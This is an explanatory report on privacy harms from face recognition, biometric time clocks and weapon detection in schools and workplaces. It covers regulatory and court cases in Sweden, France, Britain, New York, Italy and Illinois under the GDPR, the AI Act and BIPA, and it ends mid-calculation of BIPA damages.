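# Privacy harms from AI in schools and workplaces: documented cases of face recognition, attention tracking, emotion inference and profiling

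## How data capture at school and work becomes a privacy harm

Schools and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to record the faces, voices, movements and writing of pupils and workers, and to identify them, score them and make predictions about them. A canteen till charges a pupil's account after software matches her face. Exam software analyses webcam video of a student for signs of cheating, and a warehouse uses handheld scanners to time its staff. A privacy harm is damage that a person suffers because someone collected, analysed or passed on information about them. Such harms range from losing a job to the strain of working under a camera all day.

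*Consent in Schools*, a December 2026 essay by the campaign group Privacy International, lists face recognition, emotion recognition (software that infers feelings or intentions) and gun detection among the technologies that schools around the world are introducing, many after some attempt to seek parents' consent. The European cases in particular raise the question of how meaningful that consent is when families have no alternative.

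### Four steps from recording to harm

It helps to take these systems apart into four steps, because harm can enter at any of them and the law treats them differently.

1. **Capture.** A camera, microphone or activity log records something a person does.
2. **Conversion.** Software turns the recording into numbers. The result may be a score, such as minutes of inactivity, or a template, the string of numbers a system stores to represent a face, fingerprint or voice.
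3. **Inference.** The system draws a conclusion that the person never supplied, such as "stressed" or "inattentive".
4. **Use or disclosure.** Someone acts on the result against the person, or passes it to others.

Systems use templates for verification, which checks a claimed identity by comparing a person with one stored template, and for identification, which compares a person with many stored templates to find out who they are. For faces, engineers train a neural network to turn pictures into strings of numbers that are similar for the same person and different for different people.

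Data capture can harm a worker even when the software gets everything about her right. In a hypothetical warehouse, a camera films the corridor to the toilets, and a worker starts drinking less water so that she passes it less often. This happens before anyone has analysed the footage. Software then makes a template of her face and logs each passage under her name. Because she can't replace her face as she could a stolen badge, a thief who copies the database can keep using the template. Over some weeks, the program records longer and more frequent breaks and infers a change in her health. She is pregnant and has told no one at work. Her manager reads the program's flag and lets her contract lapse.

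A more accurate system would only have exposed her pregnancy sooner. False alarms, in which a system flags people who did nothing it was designed to detect, are a separate problem.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an account of what went wrong at the third step. The theory, which she set out in a 2004 article and developed in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which people share it. Describing a flow of information requires specifying whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. For example, a worker may tell the company nurse in confidence that she is pregnant. If her manager learns this through a corridor camera, the sender and recipient are different and the information is no longer shared in confidence. On Nissenbaum's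 view, that breaks the norm even if many of her coworkers had already guessed. One difficulty is that norms change, and scanning faces becomes normal once every school does it. Nissenbaum's answer is to judge a new flow by the purposes of the setting, so a classroom camera would be judged by whether it serves education.

Her theory identifies wrongful flows but doesn't measure the harm they cause. *Privacy Harms* (2022), by the American law professors Danielle Keats Citron and Daniel Solove, distinguishes physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. They wrote it partly because US courts kept dismissing privacy claims when judges saw no injury they recognised. The warehouse worker suffers lost wages, unequal treatment because of pregnancy, anxiety, and a change in how she behaves under the camera, which Citron and Solove count as a harm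 to autonomy. They also point out that many privacy harms are small for each person but large across thousands, which is a problem when the law expects each claimant to prove a loss.

### Consent where people cannot leave

Pupils mostly can't avoid a school's cameras by going elsewhere, as a shopper can avoid a store's. Privacy International observes that in most countries some schooling is compulsory under threat of prosecution, that a child usually has few eligible schools nearby, and that where there are several, the same authority often runs them with similar technology. Home schooling depends on a parent's time, money and skill. Workers are formally freer to leave, but resigning over a fingerprint clock means giving up a wage. A pupil who stays but refuses the technology may wait longer for lunch or miss an exam and lose the marks, and an employee who does so may lose shifts or the job.

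Unequal power can undermine consent under European law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018, and Britain has kept its own version. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and Article 7 requires that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it. Recital 43 is part of the preamble, which guides how courts and regulators read the articles. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Recital 43*, consent should not count as a valid legal ground where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data), in particular where the controller is a public authority. A state school closely fits this description.

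The recital does not name employers, but regulators have addressed employment directly. WP29, the group of national data protection authorities that advised on EU law before the GDPR, wrote in its opinion on data processing at work that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", and that employers will need another legal ground except in unusual situations. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, took the same approach in its *Guidelines on consent under Regulation 2016/679*. Under the passage that Barnold Law (2020) quotes, consent is invalid if any inappropriate pressure stops people exercising their free will.

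Consent can still be valid at school or work. Recital 43 refers to "a specific case", so validity depends on the circumstances, most importantly on what happens to people who refuse. Under Recital 42, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7* prints beside the article, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". According to a summary of the Board's January 2020 guidance, *EDPB Guidelines on Videosurveillance*, controllers using biometric systems must offer an alternative that involves no biometrics. A pupil has a real choice about a face scan if she can pay by card in the same queue, but much less of one if staff send card users to the back.

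### The legal tests

When consent is weak, organisations can often justify processing ordinary personal data on another legal basis. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, stresses in *Conditions for Valid Consent* that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases and that consent should not be the default. Article 6 lists six bases: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. A private employer will typically claim legitimate interests, but this basis fails if the worker's rights outweigh those interests. Public authorities cannot use it when carrying out their tasks, so a state school will usually rely on its public task.

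Article 9 is much stricter. It prohibits processing special category data, which include health data, trade union membership and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not an exception. The exceptions a school or employer could realistically use are explicit consent, obligations under employment law where national law or a collective agreement authorises the processing, and substantial public interest with a basis in law. An organisation that wants to match faces without a statute authorising it is therefore often left with explicit consent, which unequal power undermines more than any other ground.

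This protection has a gap. The GDPR defines biometric data as the product of "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms unique identification, so a template qualifies but an ordinary photograph generally doesn't. A program that estimates from head position whether a pupil is paying attention, without using her face to identify her, may also fall outside Article 9. If the school can tell which pupil the program is scoring, the program still processes personal data and carries out profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

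Even with a legal basis, the processing has to be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if the organisation could not reach the same goal by less intrusive means, and proportionate only if the goal is worth the intrusion. Taking a register is a legitimate aim, but a teacher can do it with a list of names, so a school that scans faces instead has to explain what the scan adds.

Article 35 requires controllers to work through these questions in an impact assessment, a written analysis of necessity, proportionality, risks and safeguards, before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale use of special category data always requires an assessment, as does extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with serious effects. Where appropriate, the controller must also ask the people concerned, or their representatives, for their views. If the assessment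 shows a high risk that the controller has not mitigated, the controller must consult the regulator before processing begins. Failing to carry out an assessment can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal bases or Article 9, the maximum rises to €20 million or 4%. Each country may decide whether its public bodies pay fines, so the size of a school's fine does not reliably show how serious the breach was.

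Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states add more specific rules for workplaces, by law or collective agreement. These rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to monitoring systems. The same tracking tool can therefore be subject to different rules in Germany and Italy.

The GDPR may soon change. In October 2026, EU member governments agreed their position on a package of amendments, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments would enter negotiations on the final text with the existing definition of personal data unchanged.

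Illinois took a different approach with its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), which applies to private organisations that collect fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the face, hand or eye. They must first tell the person in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. If they don't, the person can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, or for actual losses if those are higher. The claimant doesn't have to wait for a leak or a dismissal, so the law applies at the first two steps, before any inference or misuse. But BIPA expressly accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment, which European regulators would regard as a clear case of consent that isn't freely given. It also exempts state and local government, including public schools.

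### The AI Act's high-risk tier

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their intended use. It bans a few practices, including inferring emotions at school and at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It permits systems it classes as high-risk, but their makers and users must manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. In education, the high-risk list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers AI for admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assigning people to a level of education and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. In employment, it covers AI for recruitment, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. Lawmakers classed these employment systems as high-risk because they can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's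 *Recital 57*.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives exam software that combines face recognition with keystroke analysis as an example of a high-risk system. A system that watches pupils in hallways and the cafeteria for bullying falls outside the education category, though it could still be high-risk as remote biometric identification. The education category depends on how a system affects a child's schooling and takes little account of how much it records, so a system that watches her all day may carry fewer duties than one that watches her for a two-hour exam. For workplaces, the Commission's *Employment* treats a scheduler that ranks staff by punctuality and customer ratings as high-risk, but not a tool that tracks parcels. A manager's sign-off doesn't necessarily exempt a system. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk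 AI*, the test is whether the output materially influences the decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for education and employment systems to 2 December 2027, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their makers significantly change the design, and makers may keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer that never upgrades its software could remain outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

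The GDPR covers the same systems in the meantime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice the AI Act does not prohibit may still be unlawful under data protection law, for instance because it lacks a legal basis.

### How much each kind of case proves

The documented cases vary widely in how well they are proven. A finding by a data protection authority or similar regulator, such as France's CNIL, Italy's Garante or Britain's ICO, is strong evidence because the regulator has gathered evidence, heard the organisation's defence and given reasons. The organisation can still challenge the finding in court, and sometimes wins. A court judgment carries more weight if the court examined the facts. Many American rulings come before the court has done so. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim usually assumes that the complaint is true and decides only whether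 the alleged conduct would break the law.

A settlement is a contract to end a dispute, and it usually includes a clause in which the defendant denies wrongdoing. Under BIPA, the potential damages alone can explain why a company settles. An employer with 2,000 workers and one violation per worker faces damages of $2 million if it was negligent or $10 million if it was reckless, before legal costs, so it may sensibly pay a fraction of that to settle even with a good defence. US federal courts do not admit a settlement as proof that the underlying claim was valid, but settling doesn't clear the company either.

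Press investigations can be strong evidence of what a system did, especially when reporters have obtained contracts, internal messages or the software itself, but journalists cannot compel testimony or rule on the law. An allegation in a lawsuit or complaint is one side's account until someone tests it. More than one of these labels can apply to a single case. For example, a regulator may have established that a school never wrote an impact assessment, while the parents' claim that the system misread darker-skinned children remains an allegation.

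## Face recognition of pupils for attendance, lunch and entry

Schools have used face recognition to take attendance, charge for lunch and check who enters the building. European regulators have examined all three uses, and courts in Sweden and France have ruled on schemes there, so the facts of several cases are well established.

### From a face to a match

The software first scans the camera image and marks each region that looks like a face. It then aligns each face by locating landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotating and scaling the picture to put them in standard positions. Without this step, a tilted head could change the result more than a different person would.

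A neural network converts the aligned picture into a template, typically a few hundred numbers. When a pupil enrols, the system stores her template under her name. At the gate or till, it makes a new template and scores its similarity to the stored ones. Any score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system mistakes one person for another, but it also turns away more enrolled pupils, who then have to try again or find another way to pay.

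The number of comparisons matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a school has enrolled 1,200 pupils, and its software has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison. A visitor who has never enrolled walks up to the camera, and the system compares her with all 1,200. Her chance of matching at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,200 ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2% on each scan. If she had shown a pupil's card and the system had compared her only with that pupil, the chance would have been 0.001%. A school that scans 100 such visitors a day should expect roughly one false match daily. The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is a simplification. A pupil's older sister is far more likely to match than a stranger is.

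The arithmetic is different for a watchlist, where the system compares everyone who passes the camera with a few unwanted people. With 50 people on the list, 10,000 scans a day and the same error rate, the school should expect about five false alarms a day. These won't be spread evenly among people, because a boy who resembles someone on the list may set off the alarm every morning.

### Errors on children's faces

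Face recognition software is less accurate on children than on adults. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software from many developers, reported in 2019 that false matches were more common among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults. Few accuracy figures from schools are public, and a supplier's advertised error rate may be based on photographs of adults.

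A school also mostly compares children of about the same age, and the software is least accurate on these comparisons. If their false match rate were ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000, a visiting child's chance of matching one of the 1,200 pupils would rise from 1.2% to about 11%.

Growth causes the opposite error, since a template made at 11 may no longer match the pupil's face at 13. North Ayrshire Council in Scotland planned to retake its pupils' templates every year for this reason, according to the ICO's *North Ayrshire Council's use of Facial Recognition Technology in its schools*. Replacing templates keeps the system accurate but requires the school to collect each child's biometric data repeatedly.

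### Attendance in Skellefteå

The first school case under the GDPR came from Skellefteå, a municipality in northern Sweden. In 2018 its upper secondary school board tried face recognition on 22 students in a single class for three weeks. A camera filmed them as they entered a classroom, and software compared the pictures with ones the school had registered beforehand. According to the decision of Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the board kept the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cabinet. Guardians gave explicit consent, and teachers took attendance as usual for anyone who declined.

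The board told the authority that taking the register used up 10 minutes of every lesson and that automating it would save the school 17,280 hours a year. According to *Protecting Children's Digital Rights in Schools* (Jansen Reventlow, 2020), the school hoped to spend those hours on teaching. The estimate looks high because, at 10 minutes per lesson, it implies nearly 104,000 lessons a year, or more than 500 every school day. The board also argued that manual registers contained mistakes and that face recognition had performed best of the methods it tested. In its project document, it acknowledged that the system needed a fairly large number of pictures of each student and a clear view of everyone, and that a headscarf could stop it from working.

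Datainspektionen did not dispute the hours, but it decided that a school can check attendance in less intrusive ways, and that filming children in their everyday surroundings was disproportionate, even with so few students over so short a time. Swedish law required the school to record attendance but gave it no explicit authority to use biometric data for this. The GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects.

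The authority did not accept the students' consent as valid, even though they could decline. A Swedish government inquiry had suggested that consent might work for things like school photographs. The authority reasoned that attendance was different because schools must monitor it by law and the record matters a great deal to students, who depend on the school for grades and study funding. Nothing in the decision indicates that students who declined were worse off, so the authority's position is stricter than a test of whether refusal carries a penalty.

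The board had also written a risk assessment, in which it concluded that the sensitive data needed no special assessment. Datainspektionen found that this document did not cover the risks to students or proportionality, and that the board should have consulted the authority before starting.

The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection fined the board SEK 200,000, about €20,000, for using face recognition on 22 students for three weeks, and warned it against its plans to continue. This was the authority's first fine under the GDPR (*Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*, 2019), and a high starting point for such a small case. According to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, the sum was 2% of the maximum for a Swedish public body, and the same share of the €20 million ceiling for companies would have been at least SEK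 4.3 million.

In June 2021 the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm rejected the school's appeal and agreed that the consent was not voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). The school could still appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court.

### Entry gates in Nice and Marseille

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, in southern France, voted to test face recognition gates made with the technology company Cisco at two lycées, Les Eucalyptus in Nice and Ampère in Marseille. The gates were to recognise pupils enrolled in the system and track the movements of visitors who were not. In a written question to the interior minister, *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, the politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon put the number of volunteers at about 100 out of some 1,000 pupils.

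The region wanted to shorten entrance checks and stop intruders and people using someone else's identity. France's CNIL answered in October 2019 that the gates were neither necessary nor proportionate. According to AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019), the CNIL named a badge check as one less intrusive alternative and concluded that the scheme could not lawfully proceed. Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, replied that the CNIL seemed stuck in the 20th century and that the governing boards of both schools had agreed to the plan. Renaud Muselier, the region's president, promised to submit a new application.

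The trial never ran, although some accounts describe the gates as if they had operated. A digital rights group, a human rights league and a parents' federation challenged it in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020). The region told the court that it could not start the trial without the CNIL's authorisation, and argued that this left the judges with nothing to decide. The judges disagreed because the region had never withdrawn its decision, and they annulled the launch of the trial.

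The court found that the region had exceeded its powers, regardless of what the schools had agreed to, because French law leaves the supervision of pupils to head teachers. It also found the plan unlawful under Article 9 of the GDPR. The region intended to collect consent only through a signed form, and the judges held that this was not enough of a safeguard when pupils are under the authority of the people asking. The region also had not shown that badges, with video surveillance if needed, would be inadequate.

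Unlike a face, a badge can be lent to another pupil. The Tribunal administratif de Marseille didn't deny this, but it expected the region to prove that this was a problem in practice. A school with records of frequent badge fraud would have a stronger argument that face recognition is necessary, but it would still have to satisfy Article 9.

### Lunch queues in Scotland and Essex

On 6 September 2021, North Ayrshire Council introduced face recognition at the tills of nine schools, affecting 2,569 pupils. The council told families that the technology would speed up lunch service and remove contact at the till, which was appealing during the Covid-19 pandemic.

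A member of the catering staff took a single still picture of each pupil, and the software looked for a matching template. If it found one, it opened the pupil's account and the staff member approved or declined the purchase. If it found several, as could happen with identical siblings, the staff member picked the right child on screen. The ICO described this as verifying identity, but it was closer to identification because the software could return several candidates. Staff at the till could correct a mistake before it affected more than a lunch purchase.

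Press reports and complaints reached the ICO in October. The council paused the system on 22 October, the day after meeting the regulator, and confirmed on 11 November that it had deleted every template, including backups. The ICO concluded in its later letter that the council had "likely" infringed data protection law. This conclusion is weaker than a formal finding, and the ICO imposed no penalty.

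The letter shows that the council had settled little before it began to photograph children. Its impact assessment was an unsigned draft that gave public task as the legal basis, but the council later told the ICO that it relied on consent. An email to families announced that face recognition "will be used for authenticating all secondary school pupils" who wanted meals or snacks. A list of frequently asked questions mentioned an alternative but did not explain how it would work. The council asked parents to consent for pupils in the first three years, aged 11 to 14, although Scots law presumes that children can decide for themselves from the age of 12. It planned to keep data for five years after a pupil left or until the pupil's 23rd birthday, whichever came later, but later admitted that it had no justification for keeping biometric data after a pupil left or opted out.

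The supplier had given the council the software's overall error rates, but the assessment did not cover whether the software worked equally well for different groups of children. Nobody had consulted pupils and parents about it either. The council explained that the processing would be "entirely consent based". The ICO replied that asking for consent does not remove an organisation's duty to assess the risks.

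The ICO's *Case study* turns the episode into guidance for other schools. The regulator considers face recognition unlikely to be "necessary" for providing school lunches, so schools cannot use public task as their legal basis and must rely on explicit consent. A school must offer swipe cards, PINs or cash to anyone who refuses, without making them wait longer or pay more. This is more permissive than the Swedish ruling, perhaps because buying lunch, unlike attendance, is not compulsory. But the ICO also tells schools to consider less intrusive options and show that face recognition is a necessary and proportionate way to take payments, which will be hard for a school with working swipe cards. The ICO has had the guidance under review since Parliament changed the law in June 2025.

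In March 2023, Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, replaced the fingerprint system it had used for canteen payments since 2016 with face recognition. According to the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), it did so without an impact assessment and without consulting its data protection officer, parents or pupils. Until November, it assumed that every child had consented unless a parent opted out. This was not valid consent, because the GDPR requires an affirmative action. It also left the decision to parents, although most pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. In England, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 separately requires a parent's written consent before a school processes a child's biometric data, and lets the child refuse.

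The ICO learned of the case when the data protection officer sent it an assessment in January 2024. The school had completed the assessment the previous November, eight months after the cameras went live. The ICO issued a reprimand, which is a formal finding without a fine, solely because the school had no assessment in place when it started using the cameras. It reasoned that a proper assessment would have prevented the other failures. The school offered no defence, but it had already asked pupils for explicit opt-in consent. The ICO did not order the school to stop using face recognition. It made non-binding recommendations that the school examine whether cashless catering was necessary and proportionate, and address the risk of bias.

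### Lockport and New York's ban

American schools have more often bought face recognition for security. Lockport, a small city in upstate New York, spent $1.4 million of a $4.2 million state grant on cameras with software called Aegis, according to Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics controversy reaches U.S. schools as district trials new security system*. The school district switched the system on in January 2020. It searched for guns and for people on a "hot list", so it could wrongly flag any pupil who walked past.

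The strongest evidence about its accuracy comes from a Vice investigation, *Facial Recognition Company Lied to School District About Its Racist Tech*. Reporters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between the district and the supplier, SN Technologies, along with an audit by the accountants Freed Maxick. The company had told the district that, in NIST's tests, its algorithm misidentified Black men twice as often as white men and Black women 10 times as often. The auditors put the figures at four times for Black men and 16 times for Black women. Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist in charge of the tests, said NIST had never tested an algorithm matching the company's description and that he had warned a lawyer for the district about this in 2019.

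SN Technologies denied misleading anyone. Its chief executive, KC Flynn, said the audit had verified an accuracy above 99.9% regardless of race or gender. Accuracy that high is compatible with large differences in error rates between groups. If the software misidentified 0.005% of white men and 0.08% of Black women, it would be more than 99.9% accurate for each group but wrong 16 times as often for Black women. A system with 99.9% accuracy could also make up to 10 errors a day if it made 10,000 daily scans.

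The NYCLU, the civil liberties group that represented Lockport parents in court, pointed out that the audit also did not cover the algorithm's accuracy on children.

The emails also showed that the system mistook broom handles for guns. The supplier tried to train the system to stop making this mistake, but false gun alerts continued the following month. Parents feared that police would arrive expecting a gunman. The district's technology director, Robert LiPuma, told the public radio station WBFO (2020) that human monitors would easily catch and dismiss false positives, such as a parent wrongly flagged as a sex offender. The district and police did not answer Vice, which could not establish whether police had ever responded to a false alert in Lockport or whether the system had ever prevented an incident.

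At least 11 other districts in the state had applied for money to buy similar systems. The legislature responded with a moratorium on biometric technology in schools until the state had studied it. The resulting report, published in August 2023, found little evidence that face recognition prevents violence at schools and concluded that its risks "may outweigh the benefits", as K-12 Dive reported.

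On 27 September 2023 Betty Rosa, New York's education commissioner, banned schools in the state from buying or using face recognition. In her order (New York State Education Department, 2023), she cited studies that found potentially higher false positive rates for people of color, women, nonbinary and transgender people, the elderly and children. She also noted that schools could use the technology without parents' consent. The order covers public and private schools. Local districts can decide whether to use fingerprint systems, but they must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The ban lasts until a commissioner replaces the order, so a later commissioner could lift it without new legislation.

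New York reached a similar result to the European regulators, but for different reasons. Sweden's authority would have objected to the Skellefteå trial even if the camera had been perfectly accurate, because a teacher could take the register instead. In New York, Rosa weighed errors and other risks against a security benefit that nobody had demonstrated, so a supplier with better software and evidence of prevented attacks could try to reopen her decision.

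### The spread by 2026

These rulings have not stopped schools elsewhere from pursuing face recognition. *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published by Privacy International in November 2026, collects cases from around the world. The largest planned scheme it describes is in the Indian state of Karnataka, where the government wants to take attendance by face recognition in more than 52,000 schools. The system would link to a database that verifies who receives free midday meals, and Privacy International concludes that a child's lunch would depend on a face scan. If so, a child whom the system failed to recognize could miss a meal, and poor families would be the least free to refuse the scans.

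In Texas, one school district has installed face recognition at 32 entryways. Investigators in Serbia learned only from procurement data that schools had bought cameras capable of it, and the data don't establish whether anyone switched it on. Privacy International also cites reports of face recognition in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. The group, which opposes the technology in schools, acknowledges that nobody keeps a systematic global record, so its map shows where the technology has been found but not how common it is.

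Universities are adopting face recognition too. In the autumn of 2026 the University of Kentucky began testing face scanners at student residences. *Voluntary Until It Is Not* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post based on the university police's information page and local news reports, describes enrolment as optional and says student cards and phones still open the doors. The same system is compulsory for people entering the campus police department and research facilities. Students are adults and have a working alternative, so their consent is more meaningful than that of a child in a lunch queue, as long as the university keeps the card readers. The university's police chief, Joe Monroe, reassured students that the system stores no pictures, but it does store their face templates.

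In November 2024 the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, an independent expert, recommended that states ban face recognition from educational institutions. The recommendation, which followed a submission from Privacy International, does not bind governments.

### A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

Software that looks for weapons can also harm pupils, though it doesn't identify anyone. An object detector trained on labelled pictures of guns scores suspicious shapes in video frames and raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. It needs no face template, so a ban on face recognition like New York's doesn't cover it. In October 2025 a detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun. *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (WCBM, 2026) reports that police handcuffed students and held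 them at gunpoint. The school had the human check that Lockport's officials relied on. The principal later wrote to families that district security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but she had reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. On 17 November 2026 students sued the school district, the police department and the company behind the detector in the county's circuit court (CBS News, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, 2026). *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports their allegation that officials "unleashed this technology" on students without protocols to guard against false alerts. The mistaken alert is well documented, but no court has yet decided who, if anyone, is liable.

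## Face and fingerprint checks on workers

Many employers record working hours with clocks that scan workers' fingerprints or faces. Schools use similar scanners to charge for lunch, but a mistake at work can cost someone wages. In Britain, the data protection regulator has ordered an employer to remove such clocks, and workers in Illinois have sued over them for large sums.

### How a biometric time clock works

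A fingerprint time clock first has to enrol each worker. Its reader photographs the ridges on a fingertip, and software marks the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, known as minutiae. The software stores a list of these points, with the position and direction of each, as the worker's template. When the worker next touches the reader, the software makes a new list, shifts and rotates it to line up with the template, and counts how many points agree. If enough do, the clock sends the worker's name and the time to payroll. Some clocks ask for a staff number or card first (verification), while others use only the fingerprint and search everyone's templates (identification).

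Matching minutiae is geometry, and engineers can write the rules by hand. A fingerprint clock that works this way is a simple matcher, with no machine learning. So are older hand readers, which measure the length and width of the fingers. Face clocks do use machine learning, because a trained neural network produces the template, as in the school systems. Some newer fingerprint readers also use neural networks, for example to clean up smudged images. Among the cases below, the face scanners and selfie checks rely on machine learning, while the fingerprint readers in the Illinois lawsuits were probably simple matchers.

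This difference mostly doesn't matter in law. BIPA, as restated in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, covers information based on a fingerprint or face scan "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", if someone uses it to identify a person. The GDPR's definition of biometric data doesn't require machine learning either.

Employers want these clocks mainly because a card doesn't show who presented it. A worker who is running late can ask a colleague to tap in for her, a practice known as buddy punching. It was one of the abuses that led the leisure company Serco to install scanners, according to Jenner & Block's *The ICO continues to clamp down on the use of biometric recognition*. A fingerprint scanner stops this particular fraud because it requires the worker's own finger, but it doesn't stop someone from clocking in and then leaving. Fingerprint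 readers are also less reliable on worn or very dry skin, so a bricklayer or cleaner may need a supervisor to correct the hours more often than an office worker does.

A company can cancel leaked card numbers, but enrolling the same finger again after a fingerprint template leaks achieves little. The new template will resemble the old one, because a fingerprint clock recognises workers by the similarity between templates of the same finger. A thief with the old template can try to build an artificial fingertip that matches it, and that fingertip may also match the new template or another employer's. John Edwards, then Britain's Information Commissioner, said that "you can't reset someone's face or fingerprint" as you can a password.

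Such an attack takes effort because manufacturers use different template formats and better readers check for live skin. Designers can also store each template only on a card the worker carries, or scramble it with a secret key that they change after a leak. These measures protect the stored templates, but they don't help a worker if a thief has a good picture of her fingerprint.

### The order against Serco Leisure

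In February 2024 the ICO (2024) ordered Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven community leisure trusts to stop scanning staff to record their attendance. The nine enforcement notices covered 38 leisure centres and more than 2,000 employees (2,283, according to DLA Piper). All 38 centres used face recognition, and two also used fingerprints. Serco had introduced the scanners in May 2017.

The ICO had received one complaint about the system in nearly seven years, but its investigation began because an ICO employee noticed face recognition in use at one of the centres, according to TLT's *Biometric data and the impact of the ICO's latest Enforcement Notice*. The single complaint doesn't necessarily mean that other staff accepted the scans, because Serco's operating procedure required them and said that anyone who refused could face disciplinary action, as Slaughter and May's *ICO's Serco enforcement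 for biometric data use* reports. The ICO found that Serco had not proactively offered an alternative and had presented the scans as a condition of getting paid. Even when an employee complained, Serco did not point out other ways of clocking in.

Serco argued that it needed the scans to fulfil employment contracts and pursue its legitimate interests and, for the stricter Article 9 test, to meet its duties under employment law. It did not rely on consent. The regulator accepted that Serco had to know people's hours in order to pay them, but not that it needed the scans to do so, because ID cards, fobs or timesheets could record the hours instead. Serco replied that staff had abused the earlier systems, but it produced no evidence of widespread abuse and did not explain why it had not disciplined those responsible instead.

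The employment law argument failed too. An employer that uses this exception must identify the specific law before it starts processing data, and Serco named the Working Time Regulations and the Employment Rights Act only late in the investigation. DLA Piper observes that British employers have legal duties to record attendance, but none that requires biometrics. According to TLT, Serco also wrote its legitimate interests assessment after the scanners were in use and the investigation had begun.

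According to The Independent's *Serco Leisure ordered to stop using facial recognition tech on workers*, Serco answered that the scanners made clocking in easier, that it had consulted staff, and that outside lawyers had told it the system was permitted. The regulator did not fine the organisations but gave them three months to stop and to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep.

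The regulator's order is a finding about one employer and doesn't ban biometric clocks throughout Britain. As with the school gates in Nice and Marseille, proof of frequent fraud would strengthen the case for using them. DLA Piper expects few employers to have such proof, and advises even those to keep another way to clock in.

### Spain and Italy

Spain's data protection authority issued guidance in November 2023 that Slaughter and May describe as effectively prohibiting biometric clocking-in. The authority had previously treated verification more leniently than identification. It now regards both as processing special category data, which an employer can't justify by its duty to record hours alone.

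Italy's Garante reached a similar result in individual decisions. In February 2024 it fined five companies working at the same waste disposal site between €2,000 and €70,000 for taking attendance by face recognition, and said they should have used something less invasive, such as a badge. In March 2025 it fined a school in Tropea, Calabria, €4,000 for recording the attendance of its administrative staff with fingerprints, because no law authorised it. A large employer might treat fines this small as a business expense. In Illinois, the worry has been that the sums are too large.

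### A claim for every scan

The Illinois cases mostly concern the written notice and signed release that BIPA requires. Most involve fingerprints, though people have begun to bring claims over voiceprints too.

Latrina Cothron, a manager at the hamburger chain White Castle, alleged that the company made employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023). By her account, it did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle argued that her claim arose with her first scan after the law took effect, which would have made her lawsuit too late.

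In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected the company's position by four votes to three. The majority held that a violation occurs "with every scan or transmission", as quoted in Nixon Peabody's *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection* (2023). The dissenters thought that a person loses control of her fingerprint only once, when the company first obtains it. The court decided only when claims arise, not whether White Castle had broken the law.

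The ruling had drastic consequences for time clocks. Take an employee who scans in and out once a day, 250 days a year, over the five years for which Illinois allows claims:

2 × 250 × 5 = 2,500 scans

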